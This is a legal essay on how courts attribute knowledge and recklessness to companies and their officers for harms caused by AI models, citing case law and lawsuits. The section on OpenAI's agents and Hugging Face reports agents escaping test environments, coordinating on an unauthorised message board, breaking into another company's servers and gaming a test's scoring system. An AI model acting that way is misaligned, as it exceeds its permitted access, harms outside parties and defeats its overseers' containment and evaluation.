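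British safety law already makes it a crime for employers not to assess risks, even if nobody gets hurt. The *Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* require a suitable and sufficient assessment of the risks that their work creates for employees and the public. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in the museum's cooling system. The Court of Appeal held that the prosecution had to prove only a possibility of danger to the public, not that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. The European Union's duty to evaluate the largest AI models also applies before any harm occurs, but breaching it leads to regulatory fines rather than a criminal conviction.

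The *Model Penal Code* has a broader offence of recklessly endangering another person, which also requires no injury. It could cover B and C if their models put lives at risk and their releases were unjustified. An offence of failing to investigate would cover C but not B or D, because B had no useful study to do and D did the study available to it. It might not cover A either, since A knows everything it could learn from a study and ought to face a more serious charge.

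If the offence is to match C's culpability, its penalties have to vary widely. A company that skips a $20 million study, when the delay would also have hurt patients, has made a mistake close to one a careful company might make. A company that turns down a $20,000 overnight test has shown almost as little regard for other people as one that knows its model is dangerous.

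## How a company can know something or be reckless

So far the worked example has treated the company as one person who has seen both warning signs. Large companies rarely work like that. Suppose the security team has seen the first sign and the customer support team has seen the second. Neither team knows what the other has found, and the manager who approves the release has seen neither sign. The model has the fault and causes $1 billion of harm.

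It is possible that everyone here acted sensibly. Suppose people who had seen neither sign would put the chance of a fault at 0.5%, or odds of 1 to 199. As before, someone who saw both would put it at 10%, or 1 to 9, so the two signs together multiply the odds by about 22. If the signs are independent and equally strong, each multiplies them by the square root of 22, which is about 4.7. Someone who saw only one sign would therefore put the chance at

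4.7 / (199 + 4.7) ≈ 2.3%

This is just below the 2.5% at which the study becomes worth doing, so each team would be right not to ask for it based on its own evidence alone. Anyone who considered the two signs together should have asked for the study.

This hardly helps the company in an ordinary negligence claim, because the court would compare it with a reasonable developer, which would have had some way for its teams to share warnings. The difficulty arises when the law requires a company to have known something or been aware of a risk, as it does for many serious crimes and for punitive damages. Courts then need rules of attribution, which treat people's acts or states of mind as the company's. Suppose a prosecutor charges this company with recklessly endangering people's lives.

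### Rules that look for one guilty person

Federal courts in the United States hold a company guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule is called *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". The Supreme Court approved it for crimes with a mental element in *New York Central* (1909), after a railway employee gave illegal rebates to sugar shippers. *The Senior Management Mens Rea* (Skupski, 2011) describes how broadly later courts have applied the rule. In a 1983 case about rigged bids for road contracts, the appeals court rejected the company's defence that junior staff had acted without senior managers' knowledge and against a strict policy.

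The rule is harsh on a company when one employee does everything, but lenient when the knowledge is spread among several. As Diamantis explains in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (2019), the prosecutor has to find a single employee with all the knowledge the offence requires. In the opening case no employee has all of it, so the company escapes liability.

Skupski uses two imaginary companies to show how badly blame can be matched when a company's guilt depends on what one person knew. The first company trains and supervises its purchasing agents carefully, but it is guilty when one of them takes a bribe and hides it well. At the second, unidentified senior managers arrange a bribe and leave no trail, and a year later the accounts department banks the money as a refund. The second company has past convictions and puts its purchasing agents under extreme pressure to make money, but it escapes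 conviction because nobody can prove that any one person knowingly took a bribe.

The *Model Penal Code* has a narrower rule for most offences. The board or a "high managerial agent" must have authorised, committed or "recklessly tolerated" the crime. Under this rule, Skupski's first company would not be liable, but neither would his second one or the company in the opening case.

English courts traditionally asked whether the guilty person was the company's "directing mind and will". In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price after running out of the cheaper packets, because its manager had failed to check. The House of Lords held that the manager was not the directing mind of a company with hundreds of shops, so his carelessness did not count as Tesco's. In a 2018 case against Barclays, the High Court went further and held that even the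 bank's chief executive was not its directing mind for a particular fundraising deal, because the board had kept the final decision for itself. On that reasoning, companies are harder to convict the larger they are and the more committees they have.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 changed the rule for economic crimes such as fraud and bribery. A company is now guilty if a senior manager commits one of these offences while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, all or a substantial part of the company's activities. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, was drafted to extend this rule to all offences. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) already describes the senior-manager test as the English position,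 without limiting it to economic crime.

The new, wider English test could easily cover the head of a developer's safety team or the manager who approves its releases. But the senior manager must still commit the offence himself. The manager in the opening case wasn't aware of the risk, so he wasn't reckless, and the company isn't liable under either the new test or the old one.

California has a similar restriction on punitive damages. A plaintiff has to show that an officer, director or "managing agent" of the company acted with malice, oppression or fraud, or authorised or approved such conduct. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as people whose decisions ultimately determine company policy. It held that a manager in charge of eight shops and at least 65 employees qualified, so the category isn't limited to top executives.

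A California appeals court relaxed the burden of proof a little in *Romo v. Ford Motor Company* (2002), another case about a dangerous vehicle. It said the plaintiffs did not have to identify a particular officer or committee that had acted with malice on a particular date, as long as the evidence showed that people with enough authority had done so. The US Supreme Court later set the judgment aside, but over the size of the award. *Romo* would help a plaintiff who could show that some senior person at the developer must have understood both warning signs, but not which person. It would not allow a court to find malice by adding together what several people innocently failed to understand.

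### Adding together what different people know

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed the prosecution to combine the knowledge of several employees. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court approved this instruction because companies divide up their work and would otherwise benefit from dividing up their knowledge. The bank was fined $1.24 million.

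Under this rule, the company in the opening case knows about both warning signs, but it was not necessarily reckless. The court in *Bank of New England* still required proof that the bank had broken the law wilfully, which the jury could infer from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. Someone can also know two facts without realising what they mean together. In Diamantis's example, if someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96, you have all the information you need to say whether you have five dollars, but you probably don't know until you add the amounts and get $4.94.

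Nobody at the company did the equivalent calculation, so nobody was aware of a 10% risk, and the *Model Penal Code* requires awareness. A civil plaintiff might have a stronger case under the Restatement, which doesn't always require awareness. If a court combined the Restatement's definition of recklessness with collective knowledge, it could find the company reckless even though no employee was.

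American courts have been wary of the idea of collective knowledge. Diamantis quotes two scholars who wrote in 1997 that only a few courts had even alluded to it. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government use collective knowledge to show that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

Diamantis thinks that the existing rules either ignore all the information scattered around a company or risk treating all of it as the company's knowledge. If only one person's knowledge counts, a company can avoid guilt by spreading information so thinly that nobody knows enough. It also has a reason to avoid internal audits, since lawful conduct might become a crime once someone learns the facts from an audit. If everything counts, companies will spend too much on compliance. JPMorgan already had three times as many compliance officers as the FBI had agents,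 according to a source he cites.

He proposes a sliding test with two factors. "Effort" is the cost of managing the information, and "obviousness" is how well similar companies would have done with the same information. In the opening case, the effort was probably small, since a shared log of safety reports and someone to read it would cost far less than the study. If nine out of ten comparable developers would have connected the two signs, it seems fair to treat this developer as having known what they meant. If only one in ten would have, this developer was probably unlucky or at worst careless.

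Like Perrier's score, this test can treat a failure to find out as knowledge, but it at least depends on how the information would have looked to other people in the business. That comparison has the same weakness as industry custom in negligence cases, because all the companies may be careless.

Sarch is more interested in why the company was ignorant. In the last chapter of *Criminally Ignorant*, he argues that when employees culpably keep information from their colleagues, a court may treat the company as having the missing knowledge. Suppose the head of security told his staff not to send any test reports to the release manager until after the launch. On Sarch's view, the company could count as knowing what the manager would have learned from them. The argument is much weaker if the two teams recorded problems in different software and nobody had ever thought to link the two systems.

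That seems the right place to draw the line for a crime that requires knowledge, because the company that hid the reports is far more like one that knew. But a prosecutor would have to prove what the head of security was trying to do. A company can also become just as ignorant without anyone giving an order, as managers gradually show less interest in bad news and staff stop sending it.

### Rules about how a company is run

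Australia and the United Kingdom have rules that put less weight on what any one person knew. Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a prosecutor can show that a company was reckless by proving that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to breaking the law in question, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required obedience to that law. The Code defines culture to include attitudes, policies and practices in the relevant part of the company.

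If staff in the opening case routinely kept worrying results from the release manager because they knew that launch dates never moved, the company might be guilty of recklessness. Recklessness would be hard to prove if they had just not thought to pass the results on. Prosecutors have seldom used the provisions on corporate culture, so nobody can be sure how much evidence a jury would want. For offences of negligence, the Code lets the jury judge the company's conduct as a whole by adding together what any number of employees did. It specifically mentions the lack of adequate systems for conveying relevant information to the people who need it as evidence of negligence, and this fits the opening case almost exactly.

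The British rule came out of a disaster in March 1987, when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain couldn't see them from the bridge. Captains had asked for warning lights, but managers on shore had dismissed the idea. A public inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. The manslaughter prosecution still failed, because nobody who counted as the company's directing mind was guilty of manslaughter, and the court would not add together the failings of several people.

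Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a prosecutor no longer has to find a senior individual who is personally guilty of manslaughter. An organisation is guilty if the way it runs its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care. The way senior managers ran those activities must be a substantial element in the breach. The jury can consider whether attitudes and accepted practices in the organisation encouraged the failure.

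This law could apply to the company in the opening case if the fault killed someone in the United Kingdom. The jury would have to decide whether senior managers fell far below a reasonable standard by approving releases without making sure that warnings reached the person in charge. They might well have done so if the company's models could kill people. But if the fault only destroyed property or crippled a bank, the Act would not apply, however bad the management was.

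The table compares the rules in the opening case and in two variations on it. It assumes that anyone who saw both signs understood them and had no good reason to go ahead.

| Rule | Nobody has seen both signs | A junior employee who has seen both releases the model | A senior executive who has seen both approves the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Respondeat superior* | Escapes | Caught | Caught |
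| Directing mind (England) | Escapes | Escapes | Caught only if the executive had the final say |
| Senior manager (England) | Escapes | Escapes | Caught, if the rule covers the offence |
| Collective knowledge | Knows of both signs, but may not be reckless | Caught | Caught |
| Managing agent (California, punitive damages) | Escapes | Usually escapes | Caught |
| Corporate culture (Australia) | Caught only if the culture led to it | Caught only if the culture led to it | Usually caught |
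| Corporate Manslaughter Act (UK) | Caught if someone died and senior management was grossly at fault | The same | Probably caught if someone died |

### Can a company be to blame when nobody in it is?

These rules settle when a court may punish a company, but they don't show that the company itself deserves blame, as opposed to the people in it. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can have judgements of its own, which differ from those of its members. Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting.

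Suppose a developer has a three-member release committee. Its policy is to release a model if and only if the testing was adequate and the safeguards will hold.

| | Was the testing adequate? | Will the safeguards hold? | Should we release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Product manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Most members think the testing was adequate, and most think the safeguards will hold. The committee's policy is to release the model if both are true, but most members think it should not be released.

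List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are logically connected as they are here, no procedure can always produce complete and consistent answers if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from the members, gives the members equal weight, and settles each question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. The committee therefore has to give something up. It could vote only on the final question and have no agreed reasons for its decision. Or it could vote on the first two questions and let its policy determine the third, in which case it will release the model even though two of its three members think it shouldn't.

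If the committee chooses the second method, the company's judgement that the model is safe to release is the engineer's alone. Pettit argues that a group can be responsible for such a decision if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and assess its options, and controls which one it takes. He worries that if we blame only individuals, we will sometimes assign too little blame for a serious wrong.

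In this example, the lawyer and the product manager may both be reckless. The lawyer believes that the safeguards will fail, and the product manager believes that the testing was inadequate. If they see the result of the vote and help with the release anyway, each knowingly takes part in something he thinks is dangerous. For no member to be at fault, we have to add that each reasonably defers to a colleague who knows more about the question on which they disagree, or that nobody sees how the others voted. Even then, whoever designed the procedure might be to blame for it.

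The opening case is a better candidate. Each team made a sensible decision on its own evidence, and the manager had no reason for concern. Each team could easily have reported what it had seen, but perhaps nobody had told them to report such minor signs, and the person who set up the reporting system did so years ago, when the company's models were harmless. Many people could have noticed that the system was out of date, but it was nobody's job to do so.

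Some philosophers think that blaming the company is at best shorthand. Manuel Velasquez argues that a company acts only through the bodies of its employees and has no mind to form intentions with. On this view, if nobody in the opening case was at fault, what happened was a misfortune. Alexander and Ferzan's account of culpability supports the same conclusion, since it requires a conscious choice to impose a risk, and hardly anyone believes that a company is conscious. Another objection, raised by the railway's lawyers in *New York Central*, is that a fine on the company really punishes innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court answered that punishing companies was the only effective way to control them, which is a reason to do it but doesn't show that they deserve it.

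List and Pettit can reply that a company doesn't need feelings to respond to criticism. If a court tells it that its teams should have shared their warnings, the company, unlike a fallen rock, can change its procedures, and the change will outlast the present staff. This seems enough to justify calling the company at fault and demanding that it improve. It is less clear that it justifies condemning the company as we would a person who didn't care whether he killed someone. In practice, serious corporate wrongdoing with no culpable person anywhere is probably rare. Blaming the company is no reason to stop looking for culpable individuals, though what executives and staff should answer for personally is a separate question.

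### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is a real case of warning signs being spread among different people. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. Agents running on those models got out of their testing environments, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for ways to cheat on the test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems.

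The timeline below combines the Axios report with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises the company's own investigation.

| Date | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | One internal team saw examples of both |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network | On-call staff, who decided that the test could continue |
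| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident | The leaders of the response, who did not know about the message board |
| 8 July | After repairs, tests had resumed, and agents again got out to the internet | Apparently nobody |
| 10–13 July | Agents found a way into Hugging Face and broke into its systems | Apparently nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | Nobody had connected the attack with OpenAI |
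| 19–20 July | A new alert led to an investigation, which connected OpenAI's agents with the attack | The security team |

OpenAI (2026) first announced its involvement on 21 July, and acknowledged in that announcement that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack. The programmer Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned the truth when, after its internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and discovered that Hugging Face had already done so.

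Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour and found that about 1,200 agents in separate environments had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it.

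OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The observations in May, the alert in June and the response on 5 July all came before those dates. OpenAI is therefore the main source on what its staff knew before the attack.

On OpenAI's account, the case is much like the one with the two teams. One team had seen agents reach the internet, and other staff had traced an alert to agents moving through the network. When the tests resumed, the people who handled the incident on 5 July did not understand either development. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

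Even so, the usual rules of attribution are of little use to a prosecutor in this case. The main federal law against hacking applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and no one at OpenAI intended to access Hugging Face's computers. *Respondeat superior* makes a company guilty of its employees' crimes, but apparently no OpenAI employee committed one.

An offence of recklessness would be a closer fit, but the on-call staff may not have had the guilty mind it requires. They knew on 27 June that agents were going where they shouldn't, and they let the test continue. As far as the published accounts show, however, the alert concerned OpenAI's own network. English law requires a reckless person to foresee the kind of harm he causes, and damage to OpenAI's systems may be a different kind of harm from an attack on another company. Someone who also knew that agents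 had reached the internet in May would have had much more reason to fear harm to outsiders. A prosecutor would need to rely on *Bank of New England* to combine the two pieces of knowledge, and would still have to show that the company understood what they meant.

Diamantis's two factors give a mixed result. Little effort was needed, since the team that saw the problem in May could have told the security staff in a short message. Obviousness is harder to judge. After the attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had not noticed, and Meta made a similar disclosure, so other leading developers were apparently no better at detecting such incidents. But the test is how they would have done with the same information, and there is no published evidence that Anthropic or Meta had ignored an alert like the one on 27 June.

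We would also need to know how many alerts OpenAI's staff received. If the monitoring tool raised hundreds a week and nearly all were harmless, a wrong decision about one of them is easy to understand. The company's records also contained useful information that nobody had used. OpenAI later worked out that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack. Before July this was information in Diamantis's sense, but probably not knowledge.

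Sarch's rule would apply if someone at OpenAI had deliberately kept the May observations from the security staff, but OpenAI's account doesn't suggest this. The Australian rule on negligence fits the published facts best, because relevant information apparently did not reach the people who needed it. If The New York Times reported it correctly, the executives' response to the two employees who warned them about security would also be evidence about OpenAI's culture.

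### Making companies answer for what their AI does

Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI but worked with it to repair the damage. Slabe thinks this was rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. But it meant that no court would examine OpenAI's precautions at Hugging Face's request. He also argues that no existing crime squarely fits what the agents did.

One remedy, proposed by Diamantis and described by Slabe, is to treat an AI system's conduct as a company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. The rules of corporate liability would then apply to the agents' attack as if OpenAI's staff had carried it out.

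This supplies the act but not the mental element. While one agent was deciding whether to continue, it produced text describing the attack as "arguably unauthorized". A prosecutor would call that an admission if a person had written it, but no one at OpenAI is reported to have read it at the time, and Slabe denies that an AI has a state of mind. Diamantis would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, but Slabe objects that these may be difficult and expensive to prove. Slabe also points out that under *respondeat superior* the quality of a company's safeguards makes no difference to its guilt. A developer whose excellent containment failed once would be in the same position as Skupski's careful company with one dishonest purchasing agent.

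Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using an AI system's behaviour only as evidence about the people and companies behind it. The system's pursuit of goals would be a proxy for intent, its ability to predict events a proxy for foresight, and its safety features a proxy for care. The proxy for care is the most useful here. OpenAI had chosen to reduce its models' safeguards, and its own review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways. Both facts are relevant to whether OpenAI took enough care in containing the agents. The proxy for intent is much less convincing, because the agents were pursuing a plan that OpenAI didn't want and that made its test results worthless.

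In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed a broader kind of corporate liability, with criminal penalties for companies whose AI products "aid or abet" crimes. MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026) quotes his reasoning that a chatbot can't be charged but the corporation that designed and trained it can. The proposal followed a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has said ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

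The proposal targets companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings, according to CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. They could face large fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of their business in the state. Nobody had drafted the bill when Uthmeier announced it, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). Legislators won't consider one before March 2027 unless the governor calls a special session.

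Fox 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* points out that Uthmeier has not yet said what legal standard would apply, or how a prosecutor would show that an AI had "participated" in a crime. A person who aids a crime normally has to intend to help. If the new offence has no such requirement, a developer could be guilty because a murderer asked its chatbot an ordinary question about opening hours. If it does require a mental element, the prosecutor will have to prove that the company's staff had it. Uthmeier seems to expect this, since he has asked how aware executives were of what their chatbots did, but the prosecutor would then face all the difficulties of attributing the staff's mental states to the company.

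It is also doubtful whether his proposal would cover the July attack on Hugging Face, because it seems designed for cases in which a person commits a crime with a chatbot's help. No person is known to have committed a crime in that attack, so unless the bill says that an AI can commit a crime by itself, there would be no crime for OpenAI's models to have aided.

Slabe's own proposal avoids both problems by making the company answer for its failure to prevent the harm. He borrows the structure of a British offence that the 2023 Act created. A large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. In his version, the prosecution would have to prove two things:

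1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute.
2. The defendant developed the system and deployed it, which includes putting it to use internally.

The company would then be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. The prosecutor would not have to show that anyone knew about the danger or that the AI's behaviour met the definition of an existing crime.

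This deals well with scattered warnings. The company in the opening case would have to show that it had a reasonable way of getting safety reports to the person who approved releases. It would probably fail if its two teams couldn't share those reports. OpenAI would have to justify its decisions to continue testing on 27 June and to resume it after the incident on 5 July, and it might be able to. The damage to Hugging Face might also fall below the threshold, depending on where legislators set it.

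The most controversial feature is the burden of proof. Slabe describes his offence as, in substance, negligence with the burden reversed. A jury would have to convict even if it thought there was a 50% chance that the company's precautions were reasonable and it had done nothing wrong. That would be intolerable if a person could go to prison. It is easier to accept for a company, which can only pay a fine or obey an order, and which has nearly all the evidence about its own precautions. The English Court of Appeal accepted a similar reversal for workplace safety offences in *R v Davies* (2002), partly because employers are in the best position to show what they did.

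Slabe's wording requires the defendant to have both developed and deployed the system, so it isn't clear who would be guilty if one company trained a model and another put it to dangerous use. The wording also leaves unclear what would happen to company B from the four-company comparison, which had two warning signs and no useful study to do. The company could only have avoided the risk by not releasing the model, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as a precaution.

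A conviction would also be a poor measure of how much the company was to blame. A developer that refused a $20,000 overnight test because it feared the result would be guilty of the same offence as one whose two teams never heard each other's warnings. The judge could fine the first developer much more, but to know whether it deserved that, he would have to find out who had suspected the fault and why they did not look for it.

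## What executives, directors and staff answer for in person

Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fines and damages, so the people who decided to release a dangerous model may lose nothing. Whether any of them should be held personally responsible depends on what they knew, what they could have changed and what their position required. At an AI company, these conditions often apply to different people. The engineer who best understands a fault usually can't stop the release, while the chief executive, who can, may not know about the fault.

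### Executives who take part in a wrong

A van driver who carelessly runs someone over while making deliveries is liable for the injury, even though his employer is liable too. The same is true of an executive who orders or approves a careless act. Lawyers call this personal participation. The plaintiff has to connect the executive with the wrong, so a senior title isn't enough.

A director can be personally liable without having given an order. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman in a California housing complex put up outdoor lights after a burglary. The directors of the owners' association told her to remove them, and on a night when the lights were off, an intruder raped and robbed her. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the directors personally. It held that directors can be liable if they knew, or reasonably should have known, of a danger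 under their control and carelessly failed to deal with it. But the plaintiff must show that a sensible person who knew what the directors knew would have acted differently.

That last condition helps executives who know little. A chief executive who read the 10% estimate in the worked example and approved the release without the study would have trouble defending himself. He would have a much better defence if his staff had told him only that testing was complete, unless he knew something else that should have worried him, such as that the team had finished months early.

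### Crimes that require no knowledge

In a few industries, American courts can convict an executive who neither took part in an offence nor knew about it. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. Some of the drugs it shipped were mislabelled or below standard strength. The jury couldn't agree about the company, but it convicted Dotterweich. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, holding that the offence covered everyone with "a responsible share" in the illegal shipment. Justice Felix Frankfurter admitted that this could be hard on innocent people. He thought Congress had preferred to put the risk on those who at least had the opportunity to inform themselves, rather than on the public, who had none.

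The Court explained the rule, now called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors wrote to him in 1970 about insanitary conditions at a warehouse in Philadelphia, and in early 1972 about rodents at another in Baltimore. When they returned to Baltimore that March, they still found signs of rodents. Park said he had checked that the local manager was dealing with the problem and didn't see what more he could usefully have done. The jury convicted him, and he was fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. A prosecutor has to show that the executive's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. The Philadelphia letter counted against Park because it had given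 him reason to doubt that he could rely on his subordinates.

An executive has a defence if he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. Once he produces some evidence of this, the prosecutor has to disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Ignorance alone does not make him powerless. A chief executive who didn't know about a test result but could have asked for it had the power to act on it. He might not have had that power if the board had taken decisions about releases away from him.

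Penalties are usually light, but they can include prison. Austin DeCoster and his son Peter ran an Iowa egg company whose eggs gave thousands of people salmonella in 2010. Tests had repeatedly found the bacteria in the company's barns and hens. The DeCosters pleaded guilty, although prosecutors accepted that they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated. A judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison, and a divided appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. One of the two judges in the majority based that decision on the DeCosters' negligence.

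The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies mainly to food, drugs, medical devices and some kinds of pollution, and Congress has not extended it to general-purpose AI models. Extending it would remove one incentive to stay ignorant, because executives could no longer escape liability by saying that nobody had told them. But the executive in United States v. Park could easily tell that the law required a food warehouse to be free of rodents, whereas nobody has settled how much testing an AI model needs. The doctrine would be fairer if it covered only definite duties, such as carrying out a study that the company's own published policy requires.

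### The claims against Sam Altman

Florida's complaint of 1 June 2026 bases its claims against Altman on his personal participation. It names him in nine of its ten counts, including negligence and gross negligence, but not in the count for fraudulent misrepresentation. The state alleges that he personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment, and chose which features went into production. It also alleges that when safety staff asked for more time to test GPT-4o, he "personally overruled them".

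That last allegation is the strongest because it connects Altman with a particular decision, whereas almost any chief executive directs and approves what his company does in a general way. But the complaint doesn't identify who asked for more time or what they were worried about. If they had told Altman that the model might encourage suicidal users, and he had no good reason to refuse them, he could have been reckless about the harm that followed. If they wanted to finish tests for biological weapons risks, overruling them would have had little to do with the deaths in these cases.

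Several bereaved families have also named Altman in suits in California. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died after taking a combination of drugs, accuse OpenAI of skipping necessary tests to keep up with competitors, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). Alice Carrier's mother wants punitive damages from both Altman and the company, IBTimes UK reports. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). Altman's state of mind would matter in these cases even if he were not a defendant, because an officer's malice can make the company liable for punitive damages.

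OpenAI has called the deaths heartbreaking. It says Nelson and Wan used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available and maintains that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly. Altman's answer to Florida has so far been procedural. A footnote in the federal filings says he "is not making a general appearance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. He can therefore still argue that Florida's courts have no authority over him because he lives in California, a defence that doesn't help him in the San Francisco cases. *Doe v. Thompson* (1993) supports his argument. In that case, Florida's highest court refused to let a woman sue the Texas-based head of the company behind 7-Eleven over an attack at one of its shops. The court held that his actions elsewhere as a corporate officer didn't give Florida authority over him personally, but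 it allowed for exceptions in cases of fraud and other intentional misconduct. This gives Florida a good reason to accuse Altman of wilful conduct.

The rulings so far have not dealt with Altman's personal liability. In April, a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss a suit against OpenAI and Altman over a murder and suicide. The defendants had objected that the family was already suing in state court, but the judge found the two cases different enough for both to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that another federal judge returned Florida's case to state court in September.

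Two weeks later, Florida asked for an order to stop both OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Bolado (2026), in *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). An order against a company normally binds its officers too. Naming Altman would matter mainly if he left OpenAI, because the order could still bind him at his next company.

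### Directors and the duty of oversight

A board of directors appoints the chief executive and supervises the company, but it doesn't manage daily work. Most large American companies, including OpenAI's main for-profit company, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight for directors. It takes its name from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to settle claims over illegal payments to doctors. A plaintiff can prove a breach in either of two ways:

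1. The directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to them.
2. They had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, or ignored the problems it revealed.

Both require bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross carelessness is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called this possibly the hardest claim in company law to win, and for two decades courts dismissed nearly all such claims before trial.

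*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first branch more useful to plaintiffs. Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received several worrying test results, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report such results. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Delaware's highest court let the case proceed, holding that the directors had to make a good-faith effort to oversee food safety because the whole business depended on it.

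In the *Boeing* decision of 2021, a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to aircraft. Two 737 MAX planes had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for safety, that the board didn't regularly discuss it, and that employees had no channel for taking safety complaints to the directors. They also alleged that the board treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge refused to dismiss the claim under either branch. The case then settled for $237.5 million, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

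Insurers paid the money to Boeing rather than to the passengers' families, because directors owe the duty of oversight to the company and shareholders sue on its behalf. The company in the worked example might expect to pay for only a fifth of any harm it does, because many victims won't sue or can't prove their case. The study would then save the company $16 million on average and cost $20 million. Directors who cared only about the company's money would have a reason to skip the study, although it would save the public far more than it cost. OpenAI's for-profit company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects, but Delaware law doesn't let those people sue the directors for failing to.

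An AI company's board would have a duty of oversight before either warning sign appeared. After *Marchand*, the directors of a company that sells little besides AI models should make someone responsible for safety, discuss it regularly and set a rule for which test results must reach them. They don't need to hear about every minor complaint. They wouldn't be liable if they had a reasonable system and it failed to connect the two signs.

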